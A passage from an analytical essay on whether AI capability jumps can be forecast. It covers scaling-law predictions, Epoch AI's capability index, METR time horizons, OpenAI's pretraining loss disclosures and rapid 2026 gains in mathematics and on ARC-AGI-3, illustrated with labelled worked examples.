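The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula also needs problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore showed that it could predict how fast a weak ability would grow, but did not test whether it could predict an ability that the smaller models lacked completely, which is the case that worried Steinhardt.

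OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models did worse as they grew but GPT-4 did better. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have given the wrong forecast. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the prompt's examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their results gets it wrong.

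Extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, so this was a jump by the definition used here. But the task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, so its trend was unusual from the start. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size, data and training method secret, so it is impossible to say how much of the reversal came from scale. An outside forecaster's review, *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, similarly names the neglect of algorithmic advances, such as the ability to take images as input, as the biggest limitation of its own method.

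### Predicting one score from others

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses 77 public models from 21 families. The models' scores on eight common benchmarks mostly rose and fell together. A single number per model, roughly a weighted average of its scores, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three numbers accounted for about 97 percent. Within each family, the single number rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

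The researchers then related these three numbers, *S*₁ to *S*₃, to accuracy on another task:

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*

The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. If the right-hand side is −4, −3 and −2 for three models of increasing ability, their accuracies are 2, 5 and 12 percent. If ability keeps growing at the same pace, the formula predicts 50 percent two steps later and 88 percent four steps later. A straight line through the last two accuracies would give 26 and 41 percent. Someone using the straight line would therefore see 88 percent as a jump, even though the formula predicted it.

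Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and used it to predict the scores of the 30 stronger models. They tested it on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on training computation alone. They were often right about where scores would start to rise, even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to cut the computation limit to a quarter because so many of the weaker models already had almost perfect scores.

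"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held up, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 58 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B. This was a proper forecasting test, though researchers had already been studying the tasks for two years.

However, the method predicts one of a model's scores from its other scores, so it can't warn of a jump before the model is trained. It is still useful to a developer who can't afford to run a particular test. To forecast a jump before training, a developer would also have to predict the other benchmark scores from computation, which adds another source of error. A smooth curve through 21 families also doesn't rule out jumps within any one of them.

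### When every small model fails

Neither of these methods works if all the existing models are guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a way to get information from them anyway. They finetuned small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The finetuned models began to beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning data moved this point further. The researchers described the pattern with two formulas:

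accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *c*

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss and *D* is the number of finetuning examples. The other letters, apart from *E*, are fitted constants. Accuracy stays at the guessing level *B* until the loss falls below the threshold *E*, then rises in a straight line. The researchers finetuned on different amounts of data to see how *E* changed. They then extended the second formula down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave the threshold for models without finetuning.

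They fitted the formulas to unfinished and finished versions of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one in pretraining loss. By leaving out the more advanced versions of the small model, they also measured how early they could have made a successful prediction:

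| Task | How much more computation the first successful model took |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

The figure for GSM8K may be partly luck, because a prediction from somewhat better models failed, which the researchers put down to noise.

An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a big difference in model size. Snell and colleagues tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters almost never solved. They predicted that the ability would appear once the loss fell by another 0.15, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters under the Llama 2 scaling law. They gave a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no Llama 2 model of that size to test the prediction.

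Larger models had already learned all four tasks in the main test, so a method that always predicted success at a slightly larger scale would also have done fairly well. To measure how often the tested method wrongly predicts success, researchers would have to include tasks that the larger models still fail.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty of predicting accuracy on multiple-choice tests to the wrong options. Testers typically compare only the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, and count the most probable one as its choice. Accuracy therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too, so even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability isn't enough to predict it.

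The invented example below has three options. The probability of the correct option rises by 10 percentage points with each larger model, and any probability not assigned to the three options goes to other text.

| Model | Right option | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Right option's share of the three | Brier score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0.38 | Right |
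| Medium | 20% | 30% | 10% | 33% | 0.72 | Wrong |
| Large | 30% | 35% | 5% | 43% | 0.58 | Wrong |
| Largest | 40% | 38% | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | Right |

The model's choice goes from right to wrong and back, although the values in the first column change very smoothly. To forecast that choice, someone who had predicted the 40 percent exactly would still have needed to know that option B would get 38 percent rather than 42. The Brier score, which is lower for better answers, doesn't help much because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

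Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each scoring step removes. Across five model families and about a dozen benchmarks, they checked how closely each question's score followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the option's probability by the total probability of the listed options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

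The errors don't cancel out over many questions either. A wrong option affects accuracy only when its probability is close to that of the right one, so accuracy is hard to predict from the average probability of wrong options. The researchers suggested predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but left open whether this would work. For any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

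A single multiple-choice benchmark is a poor place to look for jumps, because an unpredicted rise may come from small shifts between answer options. An average over many different tasks is usually easier to forecast. David Owen studied this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) by fitting curves of performance against training computation for public models from different families, as Ruan and colleagues describe. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each typically off by 20 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average will be off by about 20 / √25 = 4 points. But even when the forecast for the average is good, the forecast for any one task can still be far off. And if a new model simply gets better at answering in the right format, the errors will all be in the same direction and averaging won't remove them.

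### Newer methods

Forecasts of loss, as distinct from capabilities, have become very precise. *Information Capacity* (2025) predicted the loss of a Qwen1.5 model with 72 billion parameters from one with 0.5 billion, with an error of 0.50 percent. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, that error is about a tenth of the reduction in loss from doubling a model's parameters.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure as smooth as loss but closer to the task. They gave models worked solutions written by human experts or stronger models and measured how well each model predicted the next token, for instance how often its first guess matched the solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the important steps in a solution. When they used early versions of a model to predict its accuracy after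 18 times as much computation, their error was about half that of existing methods. Their measures also ranked 18 finished models on hard reasoning tests more accurately than loss on ordinary web text did, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.36.

Poor training of the small models can also make a forecast wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* tested combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The researchers could not fit a reliable scaling law with 16 combinations for each model size, but they could with 256, even for models with only 4 million parameters. Good settings were easier to find for larger models, so a team that tries too few will underestimate its small models more than its large ones, and the large ones may seem to jump ahead of the trend. Even with careful tuning, small errors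 grew when the researchers extrapolated, so they recommend relying on small models for qualitative conclusions.

The most carefully designed test was about when a jump happens within a training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, needs another head that labels each token with the one before it. This labelling head typically formed 975 steps before the model could continue repeated patterns, a lead of about 15 percent of the run. A warning based on the loss put the runs in the same order, but typically came only 50 steps before the jump.

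Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs, predicting a 300-step window for each. The ability appeared inside the window in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. Howe also tested the rule for false alarms on models that could never learn the skill. There were none at first, but the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs with a language designed to make the labelling head useful for something else, and Howe had to add a second signal to fix this. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between warning and event, so the original gap of 975 steps depends on the learning rate.

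This is good evidence that a sudden change can be predicted, but only by someone who knows which internal part of the model to watch. Researchers know this for induction heads and very few other abilities. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training. It predicts how much later a model with 7 billion parameters learns a skill if its training data contains fewer examples of that skill. But each prediction starts from the learning curve of another model of the same size, so it tests the effect of data more than the effect of scale.

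### How demanding the tests were

| Forecast | Did the researchers fix it before seeing the result? | Could the small models already do the task a little? | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding | Yes, without the 15 hardest problems | Yes | 1,000 times the computation |
| Ruan and colleagues, newer models | Yes, for tasks already known to be emergent | Some could | Up to 58 times the parameters of Llama 2 7B |
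| Snell and colleagues | No, larger models had already learned the four tasks | No, or barely | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation |
| Howe | Yes | No | Later in the same training run |

The forecasts that span the largest increases in scale therefore concern abilities that smaller models already had to some degree. When the smaller models performed no better than chance, the forecasts spanned less than the thirteenfold difference in parameters between the two largest versions of GPT-3. A developer who scales up a model by that much has no tested method for predicting which completely new abilities will appear.

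None of the four tests started from a random sample or a complete list of tasks, so we can't use them to estimate what share of jumps someone could have foreseen. Lourie and colleagues' count covers a whole set of tasks, but it measures how well a line fits existing results. Models also differ more after training than they used to. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows simple power laws when the training method stays the same, but that post-training leads to large differences between models with similar amounts of computation.

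### Human forecasters

People who forecast AI progress usually predict a date instead of a model size, and recently they have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

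Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had forecast 97 percent for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year before that date. The results for three of his other forecasts fell within the ranges he had given.

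Researchers' forecasts were even less accurate for open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

These are real forecasts of tasks named in advance, and some of the errors are huge. But a large error doesn't prove that there was a jump. In the invented example below, a forecaster expects a score to rise from 10 to 35 percent in 16 months. In both of the other rows it reaches 93 percent instead:

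| Score after (months) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% | 35% |
| Steady progress, three times as fast | 10% | 27% | 55% | 80% | 93% |
| Jump after eight months | 10% | 14% | 20% | 91% | 93% |

The first two rows both follow the S-shaped formula from Ruan and colleagues' method. The logarithm of the odds rises by 0.1 a month in the forecast and 0.3 a month in reality. The second row has no sudden jump, but the forecast is still wrong by 58 points, the same error as in the third row. Only the scores in between can show whether the rise was gradual or sudden, and the two FrontierMath scores above are too few to tell.

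Todd's explanation fits the second row better. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so he often predicted something between the old pace and the new one. He also did not fully appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. A general speed-up would explain so many errors in the same direction more simply than a separate jump on each benchmark. Forecasts for a given date can also fail because companies spend more on computation than expected, even if every model matches its scaling law.

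Forecasters who expect jumps everywhere make the opposite error. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to less usual ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the way scores in a run would develop. On some sources of data, models beat the assumption that the latest score would stay the same, but no model did so on all of them. Where the scores stayed flat, the models kept predicting gains that never came.

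## The record of frontier models from 2022 to 2026

Another way to check whether jumps are common is to measure how much the most capable models, known as frontier models, have improved from one release to the next. Several groups have plotted these models' abilities against release date and looked for trend breaks, which are dates when the trend's level or slope changes.

A jump is a change in a score's level, not in its rate of improvement, but it takes time to tell the two apart. Suppose a score has been rising by 6 points a year. If it jumps by 8 points and then returns to its old pace, it will be 14 points higher after one year and 20 points higher after two. If its pace instead increases to 14 points a year, it will also be 14 points higher after one year, but 28 points higher after two.

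### Epoch AI's capability index

No single benchmark covers the whole period well, because early models fail the hard ones and recent models get nearly full marks on the easy ones. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number. The index assumes that a model with capability *C* will get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

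score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and an *a* of 0.2, models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 5, 27, 73 and 95 percent. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the score rises by 22, then 46, then 22 percentage points. The index corrects for this, so a break in its trend is better evidence of faster progress than a steep rise on one benchmark.

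Epoch AI found such a break in April 2024, when the best score on the index began to rise about 90 percent faster. In another analysis, it tracked reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, separately from all others. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

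A jump in September could explain why the break comes five months before the models that probably caused it. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of 3.3 points would make the break appear 3.3 / (14 − 6) = 0.41 years too early, or about five months.

The individual scores do contain a jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, 6.6 points above the record set 12 weeks earlier. By the formula that AI Impacts applied to other technologies, this put it 6.6 / 6 − 0.23 = 0.9 years ahead of trend. OpenAI's o1 added another 6.0 points in December. Models then broke the record 11 more times by June 2026, but never by more than 3.2 points. The size of o1-mini's gain is uncertain, because the 90 percent interval for its score runs from 133 to 138.

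The index has no natural unit, which makes changes in slope hard to interpret. A rise from 130 to 140 counts as the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160 only because the formula assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Suppose the best scores in successive years are 120, 126, 132, 146 and 160. Rescaling the index so that the last two become 138 and 144 would remove the acceleration without changing the order of any models.

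The September 2024 jump is harder to explain away like this. Models without reasoning covered much the same range as o1-mini, but took eight months to go from 130.0 to 137.6, in steps of less than 3 points. Any relabelling that shrank the reasoning models' jump would also shrink the other models' gradual progress.

### Comparing a jump with other curves

A curve with more adjustable constants can usually fit past data more closely, even if the extra constants only fit noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight kinds of curve by how well they predict scores they were not fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models' scores, predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

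They also used a formal penalty for extra constants, but only to decide whether a straight line should have a break. This penalty is part of the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which in its usual form is

BIC = *n* × ln(*S* / *n*) + *k* × ln(*n*)

where *n* is the number of models, *S* is the sum of the squared errors and *k* is the number of constants. A lower value is better. A break adds two constants, its date and the new slope. With 20 models, the penalty rises by 2 × ln(20) = 6.0, so the break has to reduce the squared errors by at least 26 percent to be worth including.

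Epoch AI applied the comparison to its index, to an index of mathematics benchmarks, to METR's time horizon (described below) and to WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep, so these measures contain both a jump and a change in slope. Several accelerating curves without a jump predicted nearly as well on individual measures.

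A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on abilities that are harder to check.

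The winning curve also relied on information that a forecaster would not have had. Fitting it requires specifying which models count as reasoning models, and in early 2024 nobody outside the companies could have known that this distinction would matter.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures capability in units of human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of a software task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a person needs. A simple version of the model behind it is

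chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *s* describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *s* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a newer estimate for models from 2025, a doubling about every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, which is twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40 percent in the same measure from October 2024, probably because it compared different periods.

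These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. In every case, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would not affect the growth rate, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which is a possible source of bias.

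A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can mean a small or a large increase in its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. Progress through the 2-to-30-minute range would seem like a jump. The finding also makes the fast growth beyond 30 minutes harder to dismiss, because each doubling there requires a larger gain in ability.

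The agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both cover many of the same models and weight programming heavily. Measuring the newest models is also becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### The break company by company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist used a separate curve for each company to argue in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 occurred at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. The slopes of both companies' curves roughly doubled once.

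Epoch AI's data mostly support this. The table gives each company's best score on the index so far, with the gain over the previous half-year in brackets.

| Best score by the end of | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 126.2 | 121.1 |
| June 2024 | 128.8 (+2.6) | 130.0 (+8.9) |
| December 2024 | 142.7 (+13.9) | 134.3 (+4.3) |
| June 2025 | 147.5 (+4.8) | 143.0 (+8.7) |
| December 2025 | 155.1 (+7.6) | 150.0 (+7.0) |
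| June 2026 | 161.7 (+6.6) | 162.5 (+12.5) |

OpenAI's curve looks like a jump in the second half of 2024 followed by faster progress than before. Anthropic's gains vary less, and the largest came in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat the company's previous best by 7.5 points in February 2025, almost exactly the same gain as OpenAI got from o1-mini. Both companies therefore made similar jumps when they adopted the same kind of method, about five months apart.

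The cause of Anthropic's later acceleration is disputed. METR estimated that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Outsiders can't check METR's explanation in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

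dprkay (2026) redrew METR's plot in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the same scores also fit a jump at Claude Mythos, a larger model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump without a change in slope, but a smaller change in slope is enough to fit the scores if there was also a jump.

It can be hard to tell whether a single new score is a jump or part of a trend. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had scored 186.3 on its own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), called the gain a significant leap. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) said the score was on trend, because another Claude series would have reached about 185 by then at its recent pace. dprkay reads a rate of 29 points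 a year from METR's plot, and at that rate a gain of 6.9 points takes about 12 weeks.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks or an assumed curve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should use it to compare models and set shared safety limits. The essay also disclosed how OpenAI's pretraining loss had changed since GPT-3.5.

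*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses are measured per token with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

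Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had reported on, leaving out one unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, compared with one year at the new rate.

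The ratio of seven is not very stable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The loss also fell steeply in an earlier period, which a single line up to 2026 does not show. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and if Epoch AI's date of March 2022 for GPT-3.5 applies here too, that took only a year. The pace since February 2026 is about twice that rate.

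In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An explanation of the break has to cover this flat stretch as well as the steep one.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers one that requires no new source of progress. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its delayed improvements together and use computing power that it had accumulated in the meantime. Measured from GPT-3.5 to late 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year. A company that held back this much progress for two years and then released it within a few months would produce a flat line followed by a steep one.

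This is plausible, and it would make the break real but temporary. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is speeding up the research itself, the fall should continue or get faster. The models released by November 2026 cover too short a period to show which is happening.

Measurement problems could also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord has this concern, and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text, but doubts that this explains the shape. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new method needs 225 tokens for a passage that used to need 250, each token carries more of the text. A model could then predict the passage exactly as well as before, yet its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Without a correction,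 this would hide real progress and make the years after GPT-4 look too flat.

OpenAI also measured the loss on its own computer code. As Lourie and colleagues found for smaller models, the choice of text can change which models seem to improve faster. Part of the steep fall may come from more or better code in the training data rather than from general progress.

The link between a loss of 0.76 and breakthroughs in mathematics resembles the threshold that Du and colleagues found in small models, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because OpenAI's figure comes only from its own models and describes a result the company already knew. Pachocki also forecasts further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the current rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in five to six months. But the forecast does not specify any tasks, so it will be hard to tell whether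 it came true.

### Why loss and capability disagree

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the scaling-law paper from 2020, replied to Pachocki two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, together with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

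| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points less than o3. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that a limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

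These comparisons are the best evidence about what caused the 2024 jump in capability. Better pretraining should have lowered the loss, but the loss barely moved when capability jumped. The jump must therefore have come from later training and from letting models write longer answers. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss perform about equally well, but this doesn't carry over to models with different later training.

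This leaves a puzzle about 2026, when the reverse happened. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR has a break at that point. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that a model's benchmark score depends both on how well it predicts a single token, which is what loss measures, and on how effectively it uses many tokens, for example by working through a problem and correcting its mistakes.

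Suppose a company's index score rose by 14 points a year up to 2025, with 2 points from better prediction and 12 from better use of long answers. If the two contributions swapped in 2026, the index would still rise by 14 points, but the loss would break sharply from its trend. This explanation works only if one source of progress slows down by about as much as the other speeds up. METR's researchers present it only as a possibility, in a format that gets less review than METR's full reports.

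Anthropic's loss partly resolves the puzzle. According to Techkoll, it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies' losses come from different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. These shapes suggest that OpenAI's break is sharp in large part because its loss had barely changed in the years before.

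### Two fast rises in 2026

An average over many tests can hide a jump in one of them, and some results from 2026 are far more abrupt than anything in the indices. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post by djbinder, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

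This count is much better evidence than a list of famous breakthroughs because it covers 100 problems, including the 68 that nobody resolved in that time. The AI results were also too varied to come from just one trick that happened to suit many problems. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's solutions and a quarter of the solutions people had found over the past decade.

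But steady progress in AI could still produce such a wave, because the problems on the list have something in common. They were easy enough to attract a lot of attention and too hard for any mathematician to have solved them. Their difficulty may therefore lie in a fairly narrow range just beyond what people can do. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 5 on some capability scale, and that AI improves by 7.5 points every six months:

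| AI's capability | 145 | 152.5 | 160 | 167.5 | 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems within reach, out of 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 31 | 84 |

AI solved nothing for a long time, then 2 problems, and then 29 more in six months, although its capability rose at a constant pace. A proof is a very strict test, and more people may have tried AI on these problems after the first successes. What mathematicians can get from AI has jumped, but we can't tell from the count alone whether any model's mathematical ability did. Either way, most forecasters expected results like these decades later, as the previous section described.

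The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

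On the newer test, the log odds of success rose by at least 5.5 in eight months, or at least 0.7 a month. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the best reported score went from 3 percent in May 2025 to 95.8 percent in November 2026, a rise in log odds of about 0.4 a month. Progress on the newer test was almost twice as fast by this measure, but two scores aren't enough to tell whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

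Scores started low partly because the test's makers wanted tasks that people can do and models can't. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points higher, reaching 100 percent, when the testers used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the rest of the rise may not be due to the model alone.

### Willison's inflection points

Almost five years after Steinhardt's examples, the programmer Simon Willison drew up a similar list for a much shorter period. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, named the following:

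- In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and new versions of GPT-5.1 made coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, reliable enough for daily work.
- In June and July 2026, Claude Fable 5 could solve most problems by persistence if it had a clear goal and the right tools.
- In September and October 2026, models became good at 3D modelling and at designing games that are fun to play.

He was undecided about a fourth, Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which might have been just another incremental improvement.

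Willison's account is valuable because he uses these systems every day and notices things that benchmarks miss. It also includes a failed forecast from a September talk, in which he reassured people that it still took a human to design an enjoyable game. Soon afterwards he told Opus 5.5 to make a dull game much more fun, and it succeeded after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing.

However, the list has the same weakness as Steinhardt's as evidence of a trend. Willison chose the cases because they impressed him, and he does not say how many abilities improved gradually or not at all. His hesitation over Fable 5.2 suggests he had no fixed rule for what counts.

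Epoch AI's index has no jump at the first two points, the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5 three months earlier and 3 points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before. Fable 5 set a record, but by only 0.8 points. Someone who mainly used Claude would have seen a larger change with Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points more than the 12-day-old Opus 4.8.

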